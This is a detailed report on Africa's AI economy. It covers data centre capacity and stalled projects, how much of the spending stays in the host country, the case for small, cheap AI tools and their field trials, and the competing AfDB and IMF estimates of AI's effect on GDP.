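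Johannesburg has half of Africa's data centre capacity. Knight Frank put it at 207 megawatts in 2025, compared with 13 in Cairo. All of East Africa has about 30, according to an industry estimate cited by allAfrica. Data centres are spread more evenly than capacity. South Africa has 61 of the continent's 282, or 22%, according to Intelpoint's *South Africa accounts for 22% of Africa’s 282 data centres*. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) gives a lower count of 220 to 230 sites in 38 countries, which leaves at least 16 countries with none. It describes capacity as concentrated in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt.

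Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). Its share of AI chips is harder to measure but probably far smaller, since Nvidia sells millions a year and Africa's best-documented AI site has about 2,000.

Forecasters expect Africa's data centre capacity to triple to about 1.2 gigawatts by 2030 while the world's quadruples, according to TechAfrica News (2026). If both forecasts came true, Africa's share would fall by a quarter. Even the tripling looks optimistic. *Africa Data Centre Market 2026* (2026) lists 360 megawatts in operation, 238 under construction and 656 planned, for a total of 1,254. Africa would therefore reach the forecast only if companies finished nearly everything now planned or under construction.

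### What companies have announced and what is running

| Project | Sponsors | Announced | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sites in five countries | Cassava, using Nvidia chips | Up to $720 million, 12,000 chips | About 2,000 chips in Cape Town; Cassava is seeking money for more |
| Egyptian data centres | Vodafone Business, Cassava, Elsewedy Electric | $1 billion, including a national AI site | Chip rental launched in September; scale unclear |
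| Olkaria, Kenya | Microsoft and G42 of the United Arab Emirates | $1 billion, 100 megawatts growing to 1 gigawatt | Stalled before construction, not formally cancelled |

Cassava announced in March 2025 that it would spend up to $720 million on sites in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco, and would have the first 3,000 chips working in South Africa by June, according to TechCentral. In May 2026 the Cape Town site was still about to open.

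The Cassava AI Factory did open, but on a smaller scale than promised. The June 2026 edition of TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists it in 36th place with 285,696 cores. Each of its servers has 96 ordinary processor cores and eight Nvidia H200 chips, which the list apparently counts as 132 cores each. That implies 248 servers and 1,984 AI chips, about two-thirds of the 3,000 Cassava promised, though Cassava may have more chips that it left out of the test. The site ranks a little higher than it otherwise would because many of the largest AI companies don't enter their machines.

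It is unclear what happened to the other 10,000 chips. Masiyiwa told a Cape Town conference in November 2025 that Cassava had bought 12,000, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. Six months later Suleman called 12,000 to 13,000 an "aspiration". In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Cassava was seeking up to $1 billion, mostly to buy chips, and that the Cape Town site was full. Cassava also plans a 20-megawatt site in Johannesburg. A company that already had 12,000 chips might not need this money, so perhaps Masiyiwa meant an order or an option to buy.

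*Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Cassava and Vodafone have begun renting Nvidia chips to government bodies and businesses in Egypt. The larger $1 billion project was still under way in November.

The most ambitious plan is in Morocco, where Nvidia has confirmed a 500-megawatt site called Nexus near Casablanca (Whitehead, 2026, *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects*). It would be bigger than everything now running on the continent. At Foxconn's price of $47 million a megawatt, filling it with Nvidia's newest systems would cost about $23.5 billion.

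### Why the Kenyan project stalled

President William Ruto announced the Microsoft project in Washington in May 2024. It was to run on geothermal power at Olkaria in the Rift Valley. An agreement between G42 and the Kenyan company EcoCloud envisaged a gigawatt of capacity, according to the Office of the President of Kenya's *Kenya, UAE Companies Sign MoU on Mega Data Centre*. By May 2026 the developers had not started construction, and Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. Switching on the data centre would mean cutting power to "half the country", he said, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

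Kenya can generate about 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at its peak, so a gigawatt would equal 42% of peak demand, or nearly half. The first phase, however, needed only 100 megawatts, or about 4%. Limited electricity was a good reason not to promise the full gigawatt, but it doesn't explain why nobody started the first phase. Ruto also had a political reason to cite the power shortage, since he was promoting a $38 billion infrastructure programme and faces an election next year.

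Money was a bigger obstacle to Microsoft and G42's planned data center in Kenya. The companies asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and talks broke down when it could not guarantee as much as they wanted, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Sandy Okoth, director of the Investment Deal Room at Invest Kenya, said the guarantees would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers" in a private investment.

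Kenyan officials insist that the project is alive. John Tanui, principal secretary at the information ministry, said "it is not failed or withdrawn", Jaiswal (2026) reported for Reuters. The partners may settle for something smaller. In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026), on the news site iAfrica, still described it as Microsoft's most stalled African project.

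### How much of the spending stays in the host country

A country that hosts a data centre does not necessarily keep the money spent on it. The table below shows the estimated cost of one megawatt of AI computing in Africa over five years, roughly the working life of the chips.

| Item | Cost | Share of total | Stays in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $32.0 million | 62% | None |
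| Building, power equipment and cooling | $10.0 million | 19% | $4.0 million |
| Electricity | $8.8 million | 17% | $6.2 million |
| Staff | $0.8 million | 2% | $0.8 million |
| Total | $51.6 million | 100% | $11.0 million, or 21% |

The first figure comes from Foxconn's price for racks. The second is based on a McKinsey estimate, quoted by the World Economic Forum, that raising African capacity from about 0.4 gigawatts to between 1.5 and 2.2 by 2030 would require $10 billion to $20 billion in construction. That works out to $9 million to $11 million a megawatt. The electricity figure assumes constant use at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour. The staff cost figure assumes a 20-megawatt site with 100 employees who cost $32,000 a year each.

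Cassava's plan gives a rough check on the table's first two rows. *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026) puts the plan at 12,000 chips for $720 million, or $60,000 a chip. A megawatt runs perhaps 700 to 800 such chips, so Cassava would spend $42 million to $48 million a megawatt, compared with $42 million in the table.

The local shares in the table are guesses. A host country can supply land, concrete and builders, but it usually imports transformers, generators and chillers, so only 40% of construction spending is counted as local. The share for electricity is 70%, since power stations also use foreign equipment and sometimes foreign fuel. Varying these two shares by 10 and 20 points either way gives a total local share between 16% and 27%. Only about a tenth of the money that investors announce at the start, which excludes electricity and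 wages, stays in the country. These figures leave out interest and profit, which go wherever the lenders and owners are.

Even so, $11 million a megawatt is far more than the $80,000 of Congolese and Zambian copper in the average megawatt built worldwide. If Africa hosted 0.7% of the world's AI megawatts, in line with its share of ordinary data centres, the local spending would roughly match those copper sales. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of data centres, because more than half of the $11 million is for electricity that a country short of power could have sold to someone else.

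The $1 billion announced for Kenya could not pay for a gigawatt, since it would buy only about 21 megawatts of AI computing at Foxconn's price, or 100 megawatts of data center buildings without computers.

### Unreliable and expensive electricity

Most critics of these projects first raise the power supply. Kenya has resorted to cutting supply to some areas between 5 pm and 10 pm, Ruto said in Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*. Rwanda can generate only about 406 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt AI site could take a quarter of it. Rack Centre, a data-centre company in Nigeria, says unstable supply forces operators there to act as "de facto independent power plants". It cites an industry report's finding that African sites use 1.67 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, compared with 1.58 worldwide.

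That inefficiency adds only about 6% to the power bill, and even doubling the price of electricity would raise the five-year cost in the table by 17%. Outages are a bigger problem. Chips and servers worth $32 million lose about $730 of value an hour over five years, whether they run or not, while the electricity to run them costs about $200 an hour. Diesel power, at around 35 cents a kilowatt-hour, would cost about $585 an hour. It is therefore cheaper for an operator to burn diesel through a blackout than to let the chips sit idle, although the fumes affect people nearby. Daily Maverick's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories* describes how much diesel South African sites need to store, and the suspicion that some operators would rather pay a fine than wait for environmental approval.

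South African operators are also buying their own renewable power. Teraco is building a 120-megawatt solar plant in the Free State to supply its data centres in Johannesburg and Cape Town, hundreds of kilometres away (Awonusi, 2026, *The grid inside the grid*). Awonusi, a researcher on AI governance, objects that this electricity still travels over public lines, which South Africa needs to expand. A data centre could have secure private power while the public system remains short of electricity. In May, community groups in Cape Town challenged two planned Equinix data centres that could together need up to 160 megawatts, saying the company had disclosed too little about electricity, water and emissions.

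The World Economic Forum argues that data centres have not yet overwhelmed African grids, so governments still have time to adapt the grids before AI demand reaches the scale seen elsewhere. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer at the software company Innowise, proposes building small modular sites next to geothermal or solar plants, which would avoid a ten-year wait for new power lines. Kenya wants to charge heavy users less outside peak hours and let them buy power directly from private plants.

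These answers are decent for small sites. Cassava's planned 20 megawatts in Johannesburg would be a negligible load on South Africa's grid, and even on Kenya's smaller grid it would be under 1% of peak demand. The answers are much less adequate for gigawatt projects. Awonusi, who accepts that Africa needs local computing, sensibly suggests requiring operators to show that their contracts add new generation and don't just reserve existing capacity on the lines.

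### Empty servers and ageing chips

Few African countries have enough paying customers for a large AI site. BCG says the continent's 54 economies are individually too small to justify many of the investments it recommends. Microsoft wanted guaranteed purchases in Kenya because local businesses alone could not support a $1 billion site, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*. But it is spending $329 million to expand in South Africa, where it has more private customers.

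How much this matters depends on how many hours the operator can sell. The next table is based on Cassava's $60,000 a chip, an assumed borrowing rate of 15%, and 24 cents an hour for power. It leaves out staff costs. It also writes off the building over the same period as the chips, which makes the short-life column too pessimistic.

| Share of hours rented out | Cost per rented hour, chips last five years | Cost per rented hour, chips last three years |
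|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.28 | $3.24 |
| 50% | $4.33 | $6.24 |
| 25% | $8.41 | $12.24 |

The operator can match the world average price of $7.32 an hour if it rents out its chips 29% of the time over a five-year life, or 42% over a three-year life. That is less demanding than the critics imply. But some sellers charge less than the average, and developers who shop around will find them.

Cassava seems to have had no trouble finding customers so far. Bloomberg's sources say its Cape Town site is full. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reports that only 5% of African businesses have the affordable AI they need. Neither fact proves that a much larger site would fill. Two thousand chips is very few for the continent's richest market, and a business that needs affordable AI may not be able to pay $13.55 an hour for it. McKinsey's *Building data centers for Africa's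 unique market dynamics* reports that about 40% of African corporations say they are experimenting with generative AI, but experiments use few chips. Many firms may also get by with what the World Bank calls small AI, cheap tools that run on ordinary devices.

Ageing is the other problem. Nvidia brings out faster chips about once a year, so a country that buys a chip late gets less use out of it before it falls behind. The H200s in Cape Town date from 2024, and Nvidia had moved on to a newer generation before the site opened. Each further set of chips adds another $32 million in imports per megawatt, while the building stays the same.

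Old chips can earn more in rent than this suggests. The H100 came out in 2022, and customers were still paying $7.32 an hour for it in May 2026. Older chips still work well for inference (running a finished model), which Rees advises African developers to concentrate on because it can use less power. But prices for old chips could fall fast if the AI boom ended, which would leave an operator with a 15% loan in much the same position as a copper smelter in a slump.

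### Foreign owners and a single supplier

Data centres in Africa can still have foreign owners. Google and Nvidia are shareholders in Cassava, which is now looking for investors in the United States and the Middle East. MTN, Africa's largest mobile operator, has a data-centre venture with an investor from the United Arab Emirates. Popa suggests that Gulf investors may want African sites partly to spread their risk, after data centres in the Gulf became targets in the recent war.

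Nearly all these projects also depend on Nvidia. *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa’s AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November a board investigation at the company wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off its market value and drew attention to this dependence. An owner who replaces a foreign cloud with a local data centre that runs on Nvidia chips no longer depends on a foreign company every day, but still needs Nvidia for spare parts, software support and the next generation of chips. That is an improvement, and most rich countries depend on Nvidia in the same way.

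In response to the complaint about foreign money, Cassava's chief executive, Hardy Pemhiwa, told TechCentral that if African companies don't put in their own capital first, however limited, "we can't expect others to go first". African owners who invest can set some of the terms. For example, Cassava has agreed to provide computing to non-profit groups in eight countries, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2025), which funds their work. A government can ask for similar access for its universities when it grants land or tax breaks. It should probably do so before signing, because it has little to bargain with afterwards.

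BCG proposes that countries pool their money and share infrastructure to overcome small markets and scarce capital. This would create enough demand to use the servers fully, but it weakens the argument about control. If Malawi's health ministry kept its records at a shared site in Johannesburg, they would still be abroad, subject to South African law and dependent on South African electricity. Malawi might well prefer Johannesburg to Virginia or Dublin, but it would need a treaty or contract to protect the records, and it could try to negotiate similar protections with a foreign cloud company.

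## The case for using small, cheap AI first

The World Bank thinks African countries have more to gain from the AI boom, at least for now, as users of AI than as suppliers of copper or hosts of data centres. In its October 2026 *Africa Economic Update*, which was devoted to AI, it argued that the region's greatest near-term opportunity is to adopt practical tools and adapt them to local needs (World Bank, *Regional Economic Updates*, 2026). Whitehead (2026), in *World Bank Tells Sub-Saharan Africa to Build Small AI, Not Frontier Systems*, describes these tools as affordable applications that run on low-bandwidth networks. Frontier systems are the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train.

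The World Bank's annual flagship report, *World Development Report 2026* (2026), published in August, makes the argument in more detail. It gives countries three options: adopt AI tools as they are, adapt them, or advance the technology by building new models. The last is out of reach for nearly all countries. Five American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure this year, about a quarter of Africa's GDP. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

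The case depends on a shortage of experts. Many African districts have too few doctors, agronomists and trained teachers, and training enough of them takes decades. In Graphic Online's *World Bank says ‘small AI’ could transform developing countries*, Paschal Donohoe, the World Bank's chief knowledge officer, gave the example of Indian farmers who need soil analysis in their own language. He said there will never be enough scientists to visit every small farm, but a phone application could fill the gap. Even a mediocre tool could be worth having if the farmer would otherwise get no advice, provided its mistakes don't outweigh its benefits.

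### What makes an AI tool small

The World Bank calls AI tools "small AI" if they work where electricity, internet access and good devices are scarce. Some use a small model, and others do one narrow job, such as recognising a crop disease. A tool that uses a very large model in a distant data centre can also count as small, as long as people can reach it by text message or an ordinary phone call.

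Model size depends on the number of parameters, the internal values that store what a model has learned. More parameters need more memory, which limits where a model can run. The World Bank gives these rough ranges:

| Parameters | Memory needed | Where it can run | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion | 2 to 20 gigabytes | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10 to 100 billion | 20 to 200 gigabytes | One server | Local network |
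| More than 100 billion | Over 200 gigabytes | Data centre | Constant internet |

The first row gives an optimistic picture of what phones can run. A phone that costs less than $200 typically has 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory, much of which the operating system uses. A chatbot that needs 2 gigabytes might just fit, but one that needs 10 won't. A model that only sorts photographs into a few categories can be far smaller, often tens of megabytes. Most of the tools that work offline on cheap phones today therefore do recognition tasks, while chatbots mostly need a connection.

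Developers rarely build small models from scratch. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on specialised examples. Fine-tuning can work very well for a narrow task. One small fine-tuned model beat a far larger one at flagging hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, presumably because the large model's training data contained too little Nigerian slang.

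A phone call is the most useful version for people who can't read or don't own a smartphone. Ask Viamo Anything lets callers ask a question aloud and hear an answer, with no internet connection at their end. Such a service typically turns speech into text, sends the text to a language model and turns the reply back into speech. Mistakes add up, so if the software transcribes nine questions in ten correctly and the model answers nine in ten of those correctly, the caller gets a good answer only 81% of the time.

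### Two tools already in use

Nuru is a phone app that diagnoses diseases of cassava, a starchy root that hundreds of millions of Africans eat. PlantVillage, a project at Penn State University, developed it with the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture. A farmer points the phone at a leaf, and a model on the phone matches the image to a disease or pest without an internet connection. Latifa Mrisho and colleagues (2020) compared Nuru with people in Tanzania and found that it identified 65% of cases correctly, against 40% to 58% for agricultural extension officers, who advise farmers, and 18% to 31% for farmers. Checking six leaves on a plant instead of one raised Nuru's accuracy to between 74% and 88%.

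That is a clear success for a cheap tool, but only in diagnosis. Cassava's worst diseases are viral and have no cure, so the farmer still has to pull up infected plants and find healthy cuttings, which Nuru can't supply.

PROMPTS, run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions. It uses UlizaLlama, a Swahili model that Jacaranda adapted from Meta's open model Llama and runs on its own server. Software sorts the questions, and help-desk staff deal with signs of danger. More than 3 million people have enrolled, according to the World Bank. PROMPTS is one of the few such tools in Africa to have grown well past a pilot.

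### What field trials have found

The World Bank lists more than 100 uses of AI from over 65 countries in an online repository, as the World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026) describes. A list like that shows that people are trying things. To find out whether a tool helps, researchers need to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. These are among the best such studies in Africa:

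| Tool | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rori, a maths tutor, Ghana | About 1,000 pupils in 11 schools, eight months | Maths scores up 0.37 standard deviations |
| Microsoft Copilot in after-school classes, Nigeria | Roughly 800 secondary students, six weeks | English scores up 0.23 standard deviations |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | About 6,100 women at 40 health facilities | Better knowledge and more use of care, with small effects |
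| Business adviser on WhatsApp, Kenya | 640 small-business owners, five months | No average gain |
| AI Consult, an assistant for clinicians, Kenya | 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, no clear change in recovery |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. The World Bank equates Rori's result with nearly a full year of learning, at a running cost of about $5 per student. In the trial, run by Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024), pupils with Rori had two 30-minute sessions a week on top of normal lessons, while the other pupils got no extra maths. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra hour of practice, which a worksheet could also provide. The researchers assigned whole schools to use Rori or not, and with only eleven schools, one unusually good head teacher could shift the result.

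"A year of learning" is an unreliable measure too. Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) put the gains in Nigeria at one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, although the effect on test scores was smaller than Rori's. The conversion depends on how much pupils normally learn in a year, so where they learn very little, almost any improvement equals years of schooling. The score gains are a safer guide, and they are good for programmes this cheap. In Nigeria, too, the comparison group had no extra classes.

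The Kenyan business trial had the most sobering results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some owners an adviser on WhatsApp that used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and gave the others a standard business guide. With the adviser, owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. The World Bank attributes the difference to stronger owners choosing and applying the advice better. If so, a more capable model may not help much, since struggling owners would still have to work out which plausible suggestions were good. The Nigerian programme also did more for students who started out ahead, though it helped weaker students as well, and girls gained more than boys.

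PROMPTS had modest effects, mostly under a tenth of a standard deviation, but effects of that size can do a lot of good when a text service reaches millions of women. The trial is weaker evidence about the current version, because Jacaranda introduced UlizaLlama in late 2023 and the trial appears to have mostly tested the earlier mix of scheduled messages and a help desk.

AI Consult comes closest to what the World Bank means by adaptation. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it with OpenAI's technology to check clinicians' decisions in the background and warn them of possible mistakes. In the 2025 study, reviewers found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, but patients were not clearly more likely to recover. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. In Nigeria, by contrast, a clinical tool that nobody had adapted recommended far too many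 laboratory tests because its recommendations reflected practice in richer health systems. Most Nigerians pay for care themselves, so unnecessary tests cost families money.

Studies this careful are rare. Researchers reviewed 9,762 studies of AI in health care for the World Bank. Only 57 tested tools for frontline care with real patients and staff in poor settings, and only 17 of those measured a causal effect on health, quality or efficiency. Health ministers therefore have very little evidence to help them choose diagnostic tools.

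Cheap AI can help the public without people having to use it themselves. Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a backlog. The system needs decent records and some office computers, but people waiting for a hearing don't need to own a phone. Where few citizens are online, back-office uses like this may be the easiest place for a government to start.

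### Few people online, and fewer using AI

About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly two-thirds of the population, are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. A lack of network coverage is the smaller part of the problem. Of the 3.4 billion people worldwide without mobile internet, 3.1 billion live within reach of a signal but don't use it, often because of cost. Around three-quarters of adults in sub-Saharan Africa own a mobile phone, but only about a third own a smartphone.

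AI use is lower still. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so fewer than one person in 500 there had adopted it. These figures leave out other chatbots, including Meta's in WhatsApp, and adoption must be higher by now. But a gap this wide won't have closed in the 20 months to December 2026.

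About a fifth of small firms surveyed in six developing countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, have adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covers only registered firms with at least five workers. More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so the survey misses most of the market stalls and family farms that small AI should help.

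AI could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but only if governments first close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack a consistent internet connection. Nine in ten 10-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. Rori teaches maths through written messages, so many of the children who are furthest behind couldn't use it without help.

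Fixing ordinary technology can matter more than adding AI. In Mali, when a health programme made its existing mobile app more reliable, community health workers became more than twice as likely to complete their minimum number of home visits.

### Phones get dearer while models get cheaper

The AI boom is making phones more expensive. Data centres and phones compete for memory chips, and AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. It also expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

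That is a fall of two-thirds, though it overstates how many phones will disappear. With a 29% increase, any phone that cost more than $155 in 2025 would cost more than $200, so some of the missing phones have only moved above $200. But the effect on a first-time buyer is similar. A $100 phone that goes up by 29% costs an extra $29, enough to run Rori for almost six students.

Governments can offset part of this by lowering taxes on cheap phones and computers, as the World Bank recommends. Kenya's standard value-added tax is 16%, and removing it from that phone would cut the price from $129 to about $111. The treasury would lose the revenue, including on phones people would have bought anyway.

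Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. According to the World Bank, the smallest model that roughly matched the first ChatGPT shrank from 540 billion parameters in 2022 to 3.8 billion in 2024.

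A farmer who asks three questions a day and gets 300-word answers receives about 330,000 words a year, or roughly 440,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. At $1 per million tokens, well above the price of a basic model, the answers cost 44 cents a year. A $129 phone that lasts three years costs $43 a year. If the farmer uses a voice service instead, a single ten-minute call at 3 or 4 cents a minute costs nearly as much as the year's answers, and the caller or a sponsor has to pay for it.

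The model is now one of the cheapest parts of the system, and further price cuts will do little for people who lack a phone or airtime. The phone shortage favours tools that work by voice or text on basic phones, which need little memory, over tools like Nuru that need a smartphone. The shortage is also a problem for anyone who hopes to run chatbots offline, because phone makers are short of the memory this requires.

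Text answers save money on data. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot on WhatsApp, and calculated that its answers cost 87% less than loading web search results, because web pages use far more data than text. The teachers also used the chatbot more often than web search. The researchers did not measure whether the teachers' pupils learned more.

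### Foreign models and African languages

Nearly all of these tools depend on models from the United States or China. Rori runs on a large model in the cloud, so its operators are exposed to a foreign company's prices and rules. Jacaranda is less exposed because it uses Llama, an open model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. It pays no fee per question, can keep its data in Kenya and will still have the model if Meta stops releasing new ones.

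Its copy would gradually fall behind, though, and open models may become harder to find. Their share of notable new models has fallen steadily since 2020, according to the World Bank, which calls this a closing window. The World Bank recommends combining open models with computing capacity that several countries share, so using small AI would still require some African data centres, but with much less capacity than a national AI site with thousands of chips.

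Language is a harder problem. *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that the absence of African languages from large language models has become a major worry for the continent's policymakers and technology leaders. Models learn mainly from text on the internet, and most of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages have very little of it. Many models also break unfamiliar languages into more tokens than English, especially those in other scripts, such as Amharic, so answers in these languages cost more and lose some of the meaning. A wrong answer about a sick child matters far more than the extra cost, since even three times as many tokens would raise the farmer's bill to only $1.32 a year at today's prices.

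African developers are working on AI for African languages. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained its model InkubaLM directly on five of them, and the Masakhane project is collecting recordings and text from African speakers. Swahili and Hausa, with tens of millions of speakers each, will probably get good tools. But companies can expect almost no revenue from a language with 200,000 speakers, and somebody will have to collect its speech by hand. If small AI spreads through the big languages first, people who speak only a smaller language could fall further behind their neighbours.

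### Profits abroad and second-best tools

Critics can also object that African users will make foreign companies richer. Kenyan workers who labelled data for leading AI models earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. In many African countries, most start-up investment comes from abroad, and local founders with foreign connections get a disproportionate share of it. So even if a Nairobi company builds a popular farming tool, much of the profit may leave Kenya.

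How much this matters depends on the size of the fees. One megawatt of AI computing in Africa costs about $51.6 million over five years, and most of that money goes abroad for chips. The same sum would cover Rori's running costs for about 2 million students in each of those five years, though not their phones or supervision. Even if all of the $5 per student went to California, the pupils would keep what they had learned, just as a Kenyan shopkeeper whose business grew by 15% keeps that gain. The concern becomes serious if one supplier dominates and raises its prices, so governments should insist on contracts that let them take their data to another provider.

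BCG's warning that Africa could become a consumer of technology applies most directly to small AI. The term could become a polite way to describe giving poor countries inferior technology. The World Bank replies that a tool only has to be good enough for its task, and that countries can move on to harder things as they gain experience. It cites Malaysia, which assembled computer chips for decades before a local company launched an advanced design of its own in 2025. That example is encouraging, but it also shows that progress can be slow. Building models also takes a lot of computing power. India gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 Nvidia chips for six months to train its models, about twice as many as Cassava has in Cape Town.

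Falling prices are a better reply. A cheap model today can do what only the most expensive ones could do a couple of years ago, so a country that starts with small AI doesn't stay at the same level. But when prices fall 13-fold a year, buyers who commit too early overpay. A ministry that pays $1 million for a service this year could buy the same quality for about $77,000 next year, if the supplier passed on the savings, so it should avoid long fixed-price contracts. Waiting for lower prices would mean that its staff learned nothing about using AI and a year of pupils went without a tutor.

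The best models keep improving too, and some work needs them. A software company in Lagos competes with firms in London and Bangalore whose AI agents can do a day's programming on their own, which a small model on a phone can't do. The Lagos company can subscribe to most of the same services as its rivals, but they take up a larger share of its revenue because it usually earns less. The World Bank's advice to adopt existing tools applies to this company too, but the emphasis on small AI suits a rural clinic much better.

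## How large the gains from AI could be

To change a country's growth rate, AI would have to raise output across farms, shops, offices and ministries, though a single tool, such as a maths tutor that costs $5 a pupil, can be worth buying even if it has no visible effect on GDP. The two main estimates of how much AI could raise output in Africa are far apart. In December 2025 the AfDB published a projection of up to $1 trillion in extra GDP by 2035. *Unlocking the Potential*, a July 2026 paper by IMF staff (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), puts the gain for sub-Saharan Africa at about 4% over ten years if governments improve electricity, internet access and skills, and at 0.4% if they don't.

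### Where the $1 trillion comes from

According to the African Development Bank's *Africa’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025), the consulting firm Bazara Tech carried out the bank's study for a G20 working group on digital policy.

theGBJournal's *Artificial Intelligence could generate up to US $1 trillion in additional GDP* (2025) sets out the calculation in a few steps. It starts from a forecast that AI will add $25 trillion to the world economy by 2035 and assigns Africa 4% of that, or $1 trillion. It then adds this to a baseline of $4.23 trillion, which is what African economies would produce in 2035, in 2015 prices, if reform and investment continued much as they do now. The total is $5.23 trillion, 24% more than the baseline.

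The 4% is a judgment. Africa produces just under 3% of world GDP, and the study calls 4% a "fair share" if the continent makes quick progress on data, computing, skills, trust and capital. The AfDB's public summary gives no source for the $25 trillion and doesn't explain why progress on those five things would bring Africa 4% of the gain rather than 3% or 5%.

Sectors come in only once the total is fixed. The authors assign 58% of the gain to five of them:

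| Sector | Share of the gain | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 20% | $200 billion |
| Wholesale and retail | 14% | $140 billion |
| Manufacturing | 9% | $90 billion |
| Finance | 8% | $80 billion |
| Health | 7% | $70 billion |
| Ten other sectors | 42% | $420 billion |

They chose the five by scoring each sector on its share of GDP, its digital readiness and its importance to the UN's development goals, according to MEXC's *Artificial Intelligence to add $1 trillion to Africa’s GDP by 2035* (2025), a republished news story. A sector's importance to development is a good reason to invest in it, but not evidence that AI will raise its output.

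None of these published steps includes an adoption rate or a productivity gain for any particular kind of work, but the increase implied for agriculture can be estimated. Agriculture produces about a sixth of African GDP, so in the baseline it would be worth roughly $700 billion in 2035, and another $200 billion would be an increase of 28%. Schindler and colleagues cite trials in five African countries in which digital advice raised crop yields by up to 15%, or by 20% to 30% when farmers also got complementary inputs. To reach 28%, the average African farm would have to do about as well as farms in the best trials. If harvests rose that much everywhere, food prices would probably fall, which would help people who buy food, but farmers' incomes would grow by less than their harvests.

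The African Development Bank's *Africa’s AI Productivity Gain* (2025) also includes a more pessimistic scenario, "Status Quo Drift", in which pilot projects multiply but never grow. Africa then gets 1% of the global gain, or about $250 billion. Jain (2026), in *The State of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Africa*, describes this as the least that AI would add. But it is a smaller share of the same $25 trillion global forecast, so if that forecast is too high, the $250 billion estimate is too high as well.

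### Where the 4% comes from

The IMF team built its estimate from the bottom up, using a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to the United States in 2024. For each sector, it multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain = exposure × adoption × saving per task

It then weights each sector by its output relative to GDP and adds up the results.

Exposure is the share of work that AI can affect. The estimate uses an index that compares what AI can do with the abilities each occupation requires, and counts occupations that score above the median as exposed. By this measure, about 23% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are exposed, compared with about 55% in Europe. The other jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are mostly physical work, especially farming. A weakness of the index is that it treats an occupation as the same set of tasks everywhere, although a shop manager in Lagos may do quite different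 work from one in Lyon.

Microsoft estimates that AI adoption in the region is below 10%. It measures AI activity on Windows computers and adjusts for phone use, so the figure could easily be wrong for a region where most people go online by phone. But even if true adoption were twice as high, the IMF's estimate of the gain under current conditions would only double, from 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP.

The saving is how much labour costs fall when a worker uses AI for an exposed task. Economists commonly assume about 30%. The team assumed that savings in agriculture were roughly a third as large as in other sectors.

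A rough version of the sum shows why the result is so small:

23% × 9% × 30% = 0.6%

Labour accounts for about half of income in the team's calculations, so a saving of 0.6% on labour is about 0.3% of total costs. The published figure is a productivity gain of 0.2% over ten years. The paper doesn't list the values used for each sector, so readers can't reproduce the 0.2% figure exactly.

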